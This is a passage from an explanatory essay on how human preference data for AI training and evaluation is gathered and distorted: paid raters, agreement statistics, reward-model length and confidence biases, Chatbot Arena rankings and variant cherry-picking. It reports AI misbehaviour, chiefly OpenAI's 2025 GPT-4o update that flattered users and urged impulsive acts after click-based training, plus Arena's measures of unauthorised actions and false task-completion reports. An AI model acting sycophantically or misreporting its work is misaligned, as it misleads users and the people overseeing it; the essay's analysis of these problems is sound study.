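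Departures can also change a crowd. In *Viral but Vanishing*, Babolmorad, Bossaerts and Massoud (2025) report that professionals became much less active on investment social media after 2018, and attribute this to pressure from the American securities regulator. While they were active, professionals were more than four times as likely as regular users to write viral posts.

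## Paid raters in preference training

AI developers have more control over their crowds than StockTwits does because they pay their raters. They choose who takes part, what each person sees and how many people judge each pair of answers. The largest companies disclose little about how they do this. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds after 2022, so the best evidence comes from published datasets.

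One of the best-documented preference datasets is the chipmaker NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Two contractors recruited more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries, who made 40,476 comparisons. Raters of science answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed work experience in software. For each comparison, a rater read a conversation and two models' answers to its last message. Raters scored both answers on qualities such as correctness and clarity, then compared them on a scale from −3 (one answer is much better) to +3 (the other is much better) and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use AI tools.

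Three to five people judged each pair independently. NVIDIA kept the three scores that agreed most and averaged them, or discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points. If five raters gave −2, −2, +1, +2 and +2, for example, NVIDIA would keep +1, +2 and +2. The published result would favor the second answer and would not reflect the two raters who preferred the first.

Many preference datasets have few ratings per comparison, which leaves less to filter. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes one in which most comparisons have a single rater, and *ResponseRank* (2025) treats one judgment per pair as typical.

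### How often raters agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa corrects agreement for chance, so if two raters agree on 75% of two-way choices and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.5. HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted kappa of 0.89, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But this was measured after filtering kept the three most similar scores out of five, which would raise agreement even among people who answered at random. Its 2024 predecessor, which NVIDIA filtered in much the same way, had a kappa of 0.878.

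MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, keeps each rater's individual judgment. Two people with graduate degrees in the relevant subject and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other, as did the two crowdworkers, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs.

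Random disagreement could produce the same figure even if experts and crowdworkers wanted the same things. Suppose four interchangeable raters each choose one answer 66% of the time, the other 16% of the time, and call a tie otherwise. Any two of them would agree 49% of the time, and when both pairs were unanimous, they would name opposite winners 9% of the time. Comparing two pairs of crowdworkers would give a baseline, but MultiPref has only two crowdworkers per item.

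Human raters sometimes agree more often than the 60–75% that *TaP* (2025) uses as a reference range. In that paper, they agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled comparisons.

Raters also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in which the same rater had scored nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 cases. One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%, but this overstates the inconsistency because four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should have changed the score. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, it was about 29%.

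Averaging would not remove this inconsistency, because it is not neutral noise. The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain why the scores were lower. If careful raters give dangerous prompts about 80, random answers, which average about 50, pull the score down. Inattention can't fully explain the inconsistency, though, since it persisted among raters who passed attention checks (Ghafouri et al.).

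### What paid raters have in common

Like Estimize users since 2015, paid raters usually can't see one another's answers, which rules out herding. Their errors can still be correlated, partly because they follow the same instructions. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, for example, a rater who considers two answers tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. That rule may be sensible, but it shifts the judgments of thousands of raters in the same direction.

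How a contractor trains its raters may have a similar effect. Scores from one NVIDIA contractor's raters clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while a second contractor's raters mostly gave scores near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, though the second contractor's raters also had different and possibly easier prompts.

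Raters may also secretly consult the same AI assistant. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used a language model for a summarising task. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the rate at about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved the rate. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another.

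Newer evidence is mixed. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones, and 14 of those 44 had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar. But *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) concludes that the problem is much more limited. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) points out that estimates depend heavily on the detection method. All these figures come from surveys and writing tasks. A rater choosing between two answers only has to click once, so she has less to gain from using an AI assistant, but it is also harder to tell if she uses one.

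Even a minority of raters copying the same AI assistant would limit how much a large crowd can add. Suppose 30% of raters copy the assistant and the rest judge independently, with errors of the same typical size. The chance that two randomly chosen raters both copy is 0.3 × 0.3, so r, the average correlation between raters' errors, is 0.09. By the formula for correlated raters, even an unlimited number of them would be only about as informative as 11 independent raters.

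*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment on what happens when raters openly share an AI assistant. Five crowdworkers labelled the themes in each quotation from community discussions. Without help, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 would have suggested. When they saw the suggestions, that rose to 81–87%. The share chosen by all five rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

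The suggestions also distorted the evaluation of GPT-4. Its score against the human labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the humans had seen its suggestions. Suggestions may matter less in other kinds of work. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), shared AI suggestions raised agreement on video labels only from 0.62 to 0.67, and part of that increase may come from more consistent timing of the labels.

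Some developers now use AI raters deliberately. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) says that preference data often come from language models acting as judges, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses a set of human judgments to guide labelling by models on a much larger scale. The models in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but this is evidence of accuracy only if they aren't making the same mistakes.

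### Confident answers and long answers

Even raters who use no assistant and have only vague instructions may like the same things. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes people overlook errors in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, without telling the crowdworkers who rated the answers. The crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

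| Hidden instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, while the researchers found more (24.6% versus 12.5%). The researchers' percentages imply only about 50 to 60 answers per row, so the increase they found could be chance. They also weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis. Still, nothing in the table suggests that the assertive answers were more accurate.

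Other crowdworkers gave the same answers overall scores from 1 to 5, and these scores had a 0.68 correlation with how assertive the answers seemed. This may be because good answers sound more confident. Scores also rose with length until answers became repetitive, and factual errors lowered scores much less than refusals did.

Hiring more raters wouldn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose raters estimate how much better one answer is than another, with independent errors of about one point (s² = 1), and every rater gives an answer 0.3 extra points for a confident tone (b² = 0.09). The expected squared error, b² + s²/n, is 0.29 with five raters, 0.11 with fifty and 0.0902 with five thousand. Collecting one judgment on each of a million pairs wouldn't remove the bias either, because the reward model learns from many similar pairs at once, which averages out the independent errors but not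 the shared bias.

Reward models can also exaggerate what raters like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested them on pairs of answers that isolated one feature at a time. The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. Across all the features tested, they disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. But the bias began in the training data, where the answers people had chosen contained some of these features more often than those they had rejected.

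*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the data. It also warns that correcting a single bias can redirect training towards others, such as overconfidence and agreeing with the user. For example, if developers penalise only length, the chatbot may learn to sound more certain instead.

Penalising length can also penalise answers that are long for a good reason. Length bias is easier to test in mathematics, where correctness is easy to check. For each question, *One Bias After Another* (2026) generates a short correct answer, a padded correct answer averaging 477 words, and a wrong answer. A reward model without length bias should recognise the correct answer equally well in both forms. Most questions people ask chatbots don't have answers that can be padded or shortened so neatly.

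### What happens to real disagreement

Two raters can disagree without either being wrong, because they may need different things from an answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements came from factors such as unclear tasks or style, rather than from simple mistakes.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what a standard reward model does with such disagreement. It ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a quantity from voting theory:

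Borda count of A = average, over all the answers, of the share of raters who prefer A

This happens because of how training fits the Bradley–Terry scores. Raising A's score raises its predicted chance of beating every other answer, so the scores fit best when A's predicted total wins across all opponents equal its actual wins. An answer with more actual wins therefore needs a higher score, no matter which raters chose it.

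Suppose 100 people rank three answers. A is short, B is long with a summary at the top, and C is B without the summary. Sixty people want brevity and rank them A, B, C. Forty want detail and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B (long, with summary) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
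| C (long, no summary) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Each average leaves out the comparison of an answer with itself, which doesn't affect the order. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted scores imply that only 42% of people prefer A to B, but 60% actually do. A would score highest if C were not in the data. B may well be the better compromise, since it is nobody's last choice, but the developer never decided to favour compromises, and the result depends on which other answers happened to be in the dataset.

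Pooling raters' choices also loses information about how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose leaving it out benefits 80 students by 1 point each and harms the other 20 by 10 points each. Students are then 1.2 points worse off on average, but they vote 80 to 20 to leave it out, and the reward model scores leaving it out 1.4 higher than mentioning it. They prove that no method can always recover average benefit from choices alone, however many choices it has.

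The Borda result assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the model can give each answer any score. Real datasets usually compare two answers per prompt, and the reward model has to generalise from those comparisons, so the result holds only approximately.

### Test questions and reliability weights

The simplest way to improve ratings is to mix in questions with known answers and remove raters who get them wrong. This catches careless raters but not necessarily biased ones. In the experiment on assertiveness, raters marked down answers written for a different prompt more than 97% of the time but still missed errors in confident answers. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people failed about 12% of test questions, and having AI suggestions did not significantly change that share. Test questions aimed at a specific bias, such as a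 confident wrong answer beside a hesitant correct one, might catch biased raters more reliably. But someone has to know about the bias and write the questions, whereas on Estimize every forecast becomes a test question when the company reports its earnings.

Where nobody knows the answers, developers can estimate reliability from the ratings themselves. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979. A simplified version for two-way choices works like this:

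1. Take the majority choice on each pair as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy, p, as the share of pairs on which she matches the current guesses.
3. Recalculate each guess, giving every rater's vote the weight ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing. A match with an answer that is 80% likely to be right now counts as 0.8 of a match.

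A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. If one 90% rater disagrees with two 60% raters, the method chooses the 90% rater's answer and gives it an 80% chance of being right (assuming independent errors). The full method estimates separate error rates for each possible answer, so it can also correct for a rater who picks the first answer too often.

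The method works only if most raters' errors are independent. Suppose five people rate 100 pairs, and the longer answer is more accurate in 70 of them. Four people always choose the longer answer, and the fifth always chooses the more accurate one. The majority chooses the longer answer every time, so the method estimates that the four are 100% accurate and the fifth is 70% accurate, when the reverse is true. If the five had been picking stocks, later prices would have exposed the mistake.

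Later methods estimate reliability during training. *RE-PO* (2025) used the same kind of repeated estimation on MultiPref's 227 raters and found a reliable majority and a smaller group that deserved less weight. Models trained this way scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, but another language model judges the answers in that benchmark, so the higher scores don't show that the trained models became more accurate. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead gives each comparison its own weight, and depends on most comparisons being reliable.

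*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower problem of raters copying from AI. Its method scores raters by how much their answers agree with other raters' after discounting the agreement that a language model's labels would explain. This should reduce the credit that copiers get for agreeing with one another, but it can't detect a bias that raters share independently of AI.

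### Keeping disagreement, and hiring experts

Another approach is to preserve disagreement among raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, enough to show roughly how opinion divides. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains on the fraction of raters who preferred each answer, rather than on a majority label.

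Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested them on data in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer for half the comparisons and the less harmful answer for the other half. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick chatbots into giving harmful answers that look helpful, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted ranges did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. When the researchers used the average of the range instead, the model scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time, so the improvement came from treating disagreement between raters as a reason for caution.

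Estimating disagreement among raters requires several judgments per pair of answers, or at least a model that can infer disagreement from similar pairs. The estimate doesn't show whether a dissenting minority has different needs or has noticed a mistake. Reported earnings eventually show which Estimize forecasters were closer, but raters' judgments have no comparable outcome to show whether, say, 30% of them were right to dislike an answer.

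Developers can also hire experts, give raters a detailed rubric, or do both, as NVIDIA did. Its rubric prioritizes overall helpfulness, then correctness, and treats length as little more than a tie-breaker. Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4% and 73.7% on two benchmarks, about 10 points higher than earlier ones. But the dataset also had newer and more varied prompts and was over four times the size of its predecessor, so the experts and the rubric may explain only part of the gain.

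Hosking and colleagues found more direct evidence that a checklist changes what raters pay attention to. When people checked answers for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores tracked almost every type of error more closely. But a rubric replaces the raters' shared taste with the judgment of whoever wrote it, so a mistake in the rubric biases every rater in the same way. Experts can also disagree, as those in MultiPref did half the time, and some answers are too hard for them to check.

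Choosing experts over a crowd also assumes that the experts are better, which preference data can't confirm. On Estimize, the crowd's earnings forecast beat the average forecast of Wall Street's professional analysts more than half the time, although most people would probably have trusted the analysts before companies reported their earnings.

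## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by public vote

Chatbot Arena is a free website that ranks AI models by the votes of volunteers. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". She can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after she votes. It combines the votes into a public ranking, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes as a widely cited measure of model quality.

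The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. In October 2026 the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). The company says it has tens of millions of visitors a month (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). It earns about $100 million a year from paid evaluations, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Its customers include AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks also pay it.

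### From votes to ranks

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site's original design. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on some 50 models. A model's share of wins depends on which opponents it faces, so the site instead fits a Bradley–Terry score for each model. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another has a 64% chance of winning a vote between them. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose scores are clearly higher, allowing for statistical uncertainty, so several models can share a rank.

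To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge some of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. These "experts" spent three to five minutes on each pair and looked up facts online. Each pair compared an answer from GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model from OpenAI, with one from a weaker model.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Crowd agreed with expert 1 | Crowd agreed with expert 2 | Experts agreed with each other |
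|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality, but the crowd and the experts would often agree by chance because both usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo. It won 76–81% of the time with the crowd and 83–89% of the time with the experts, which would produce 67–75% agreement by chance, ignoring ties. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, therefore ranges from slightly below zero to about 0.42 between the crowd and an expert.

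The crowd and the experts agreed on which model was better, but much less on which answers were better. That may be enough for a ranking, since voters' mistakes, if random, shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. But Chiang and colleagues attribute much of the crowd's extra disagreement with the experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. If one model's errors are easier to overlook than another's, the ranking may be wrong, and more votes won't correct it.

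### How the votes compare with blind forecasts

Arena voters, like Estimize users since 2015, judge without seeing what others chose. The site also hides the models' names, so voters can't favour a famous model unless they work out which one they are talking to, and some try to do this by asking it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 the site strengthened a filter that discards votes from conversations in which the user tried to identify the model. Those votes made up less than 4% of the total. Another filter limits how often the same prompt can count, and removes about 10% of votes.

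Unlike Estimize users, who all forecast the same reported number, Arena voters choose their own questions. A voter knows what she wanted from her prompt, which a paid rater would have to guess. But she may have asked because she didn't know the answer, and then she may not be able to tell whether a response is correct.

A voter's choice of question affects which model wins. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B, an older Meta model, on 30 sampled prompts per topic, with another language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. A crowd that asked only about films would rank the two models almost equally. When both answers are good enough, smaller differences, such as a friendlier tone, are more likely to decide the vote.

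Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may not resemble other people's. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time, with the share in languages other than English rising from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. If the site retires a model early, that model's score reflects only the older mix. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, removing one of four models halfway through such a change altered the order of the other three.

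Voters have no track record because nothing later shows whether they were right, so the site can only compare them with other voters. Chiang and colleagues tested a method that flags people whose votes differ too much from earlier votes on the same pairs of models. It caught 13 of 25 users who had behaved oddly, for example by typing "hi" a hundred times, and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users. In September 2025 the site began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Like the reliability weights for paid raters, these checks can catch careless voters but not a bias that most of the crowd shares. People with a stake in the ranking may also vote in bad faith to manipulate it.

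### Adjusting for style

In 2024, LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, tried to separate what models write from how they write it. The method, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), adds a style term to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the chance of A beating B depends on

u_A − u_B + γz

instead of only on the gap between the two models' scores, u_A − u_B. Here z measures the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly that difference affects votes. For length,

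z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which the researchers then rescale so that different style features are comparable. Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional. An answer of 520 tokens (words or parts of words) against one of 500 gives 0.02 before rescaling, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. The regression estimates γ and the models' scores together, and it treats three kinds of formatting in the same way.

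| Style feature | γ with all four features | γ with formatting only | γ with length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Length mattered far more than formatting. If the regression measures length differences in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of the time instead of 50%. Formatting looks more important when the regression leaves out length, presumably because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long.

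The adjustment changed some ranks a lot:

| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The regression gives every model its own score, so it estimates γ from how votes on the same two models change with the difference in answer length. It therefore doesn't simply penalise models that write long answers. Suppose X and Y win equally often when their answers are the same length, but X wins 56% of the time when its answer is much longer. The extra 6 percentage points count as the effect of length.

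The adjustment, like a length penalty in training, also takes credit away from answers that are long for a good reason. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposed randomised trials to separate deserved from undeserved credit.

The adjustment also covers only the features someone has thought to measure. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended it to tone and emojis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When the regression included the other features, tone had much smaller coefficients than length (0.029 for very positive answers and −0.026 for neutral ones), and the coefficient for emojis was close to zero. Adjusting for tone and emojis still lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7.

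A style adjustment that works for one kind of question may not work for another. In August 2025 the site found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it returned to unadjusted scores for that ranking. Adjusting for style also can't correct a vote for a false answer over a true one of the same length, format and tone.

The same method can handle other biases if the site records what causes them. In March 2026 the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats, partway through, into contests between two models. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. When the site started counting these votes in May, it added a term to the regression for each bias.

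### Publishing the best of many variants

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the Arena score of an experimental version of Maverick, which had reached second place. The version that people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when the site tested it. In an example from Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, the experimental version was asked what time it was and produced several bulleted options with bold text and emojis, but didn't answer.

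Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March. A company could test several variants and publish only the score of the one it released.

This inflates scores even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose three variants each have a true score of 1,200, but because each has a limited number of votes, they measure 1,188, 1,203 and 1,215. The company releases the third and publishes 1,215. In general, if the measured scores of N equal variants have a standard error of s,

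expected best score = true score + s × e_N

where e_N is the average of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, which takes roughly 1,200 votes, the best of 27 identical variants would appear about 20 points better than it is.

New votes on the released variant shrink this error. Its average score would be inflated by 10 points after another 1,200 votes, and by 2 after 10,800 more.

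Variants usually differ, though. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 10. The best of 27 would then score about 45 points above the average variant. About 9 of those points would be luck, which fresh votes would remove, and 36 would be a real difference in how much Arena voters like the variant. But voters may like it because it is more accurate or because it is more cheerful. Collecting more votes wouldn't show which, and the Llama 4 episode suggests that cheerfulness can matter a great deal.

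Singh and colleagues also tried this with real models. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is well within the margin of error of about 20 points on each score, so it illustrates how much scores can differ by chance rather than a fault in the voting. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

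### The operators' reply

The site's operators dispute much of this. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they argue that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues counter that only some developers seemed to know about the policy. They found no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of them work at Cohere, a company with models on the ranking.

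The two sides also disagree about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues mention a gain of about 100 points from ten simulated variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. The operators object that these numbers depend entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. The operators' simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14, so the operators' figure for the gain from luck is plausible.

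A technical note by the operators, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that real differences between variants are not a problem, because a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model. This argument holds only if the variant voters like most is also the best one for its users.

The software developer Simon Willison raised a different objection. If a company can submit dozens of variants and leave most of the scores unpublished, outsiders learn less about how well it builds models. They also can't tell a strong first attempt from the best of 27 variants.

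Developers get data from the site as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The operators reply that open models account for 40.9% of the data. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding the two categories gives 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

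Since September 2025, Chatbot Arena has marked the scores of models it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The new votes should correct most of the inflation that comes from choosing a variant with a lucky test score. The label doesn't show how many variants the company tried or what voters liked about the one it chose.

### Agreement with tests that have right answers

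No recent study appears to directly compare Arena ranks with scores on tests that have an answer key, so the evidence is indirect. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested each version on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

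| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on Arena-Hard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Wins on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while MMLU scores fell slightly. A developer could therefore make a model much better at Arena's kind of question without adding to its knowledge. The operators point out that a language model, not people, judges Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't prove that Arena votes would have improved as much. Singh and colleagues had anticipated this objection, citing a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena's human rankings. But a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on Arena data.

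When models differ more in ability, votes probably largely reflect that difference. In a draft paper on the demand for language models, the economist Elhadi Caoui estimates that greater intelligence accounts for 61% of the average user's gain from better models, and for 71% in coding. This suggests that intelligence matters most where users can most easily see whether an answer worked, though other qualities still account for a good part of the gain.

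Individual votes look less reliable. Surge AI's staff checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer containing a made-up quotation from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers judge poorly, and its figure is much higher than the 17–27% disagreement that Chiang and colleagues found between the crowd and experts. Part of the gap may be because the votes Surge AI checked were between more evenly matched models, since all of Chiang and colleagues' pairs included a clearly stronger model.

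*Style Over Substance* (2025) found a similar weakness outside Arena. Evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities significantly improved language-model judges' evaluations but not the crowd's. By contrast, Hosking and colleagues found that a checklist made people's scores reflect errors more closely.

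Arena itself has begun to rank models on what happens when they carry out tasks. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, uses signs such as whether users download the resulting file and whether the model's commands fail. In October the company added an Alignment Index, which measures how often models take unauthorised actions, attribute things to the wrong source or falsely report finishing a task.

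Some of these signs are closer to ground truth than a vote, but they can also mislead. The first measure of how models handled failed commands covered only sessions where something had gone wrong, so a model that never failed got no credit. Arena replaced it in October 2026 with the rate of failures per command, and many models' scores shifted. Arena now uses a language model to determine what counts as a failure.

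## The 2025 GPT-4o update: training on users' thumbs-up clicks

Arena voters compare two answers, but people using OpenAI's ChatGPT usually see only one, which they can rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after using these clicks as an extra reward in training. The company withdrew the update within days because it was too *sycophantic*, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement OpenAI published a few days earlier.

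### What the tests showed before release

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. (The shorter statement implies that clicks already played some part in training, so it is unclear how big a change the new reward was.)

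Before the release, OpenAI checked the update in three main ways besides its safety tests. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, looked generally good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with everyone else, those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

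The A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on such a test whether or not its advice has improved.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

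### What OpenAI knows about the cause

OpenAI established what it had changed, what its tests had shown and that the updated model was sycophantic, but it is much less sure about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks "likely" amplified the problem. OpenAI has not reported retraining the model without the click reward and comparing the two versions, which would test the clicks' effect. The claim that the clicks caused the sycophancy is therefore still a plausible guess, though one made by the people with the best data.

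Simple arithmetic shows how an added reward can weaken another. Suppose training maximises

total reward = (1 − w) × main reward + w × click reward

and the main reward gives a frank answer 6 points and a flattering one 5, while the click reward gives them 4 and 7. With w = 0.2, the frank answer wins by 5.6 to 5.4. With w = 0.3, the flattering answer wins by the same score. A small change in the weights can reverse what training encourages, and two changes that are harmless separately could do it together. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own.)

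OpenAI also suspected that memory contributed to the sycophancy. It had seen cases where remembering things about a user made the problem worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) has since provided some. In tests of 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before her message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This makes OpenAI's suspicion more credible, although it is not direct evidence about the April update.

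### How a click becomes a target

A click records how satisfied a user is at that moment. A woman who asks ChatGPT whether to quit her job can click thumbs-up as soon as she has read the reply, but she may not know for a year whether the advice was good.

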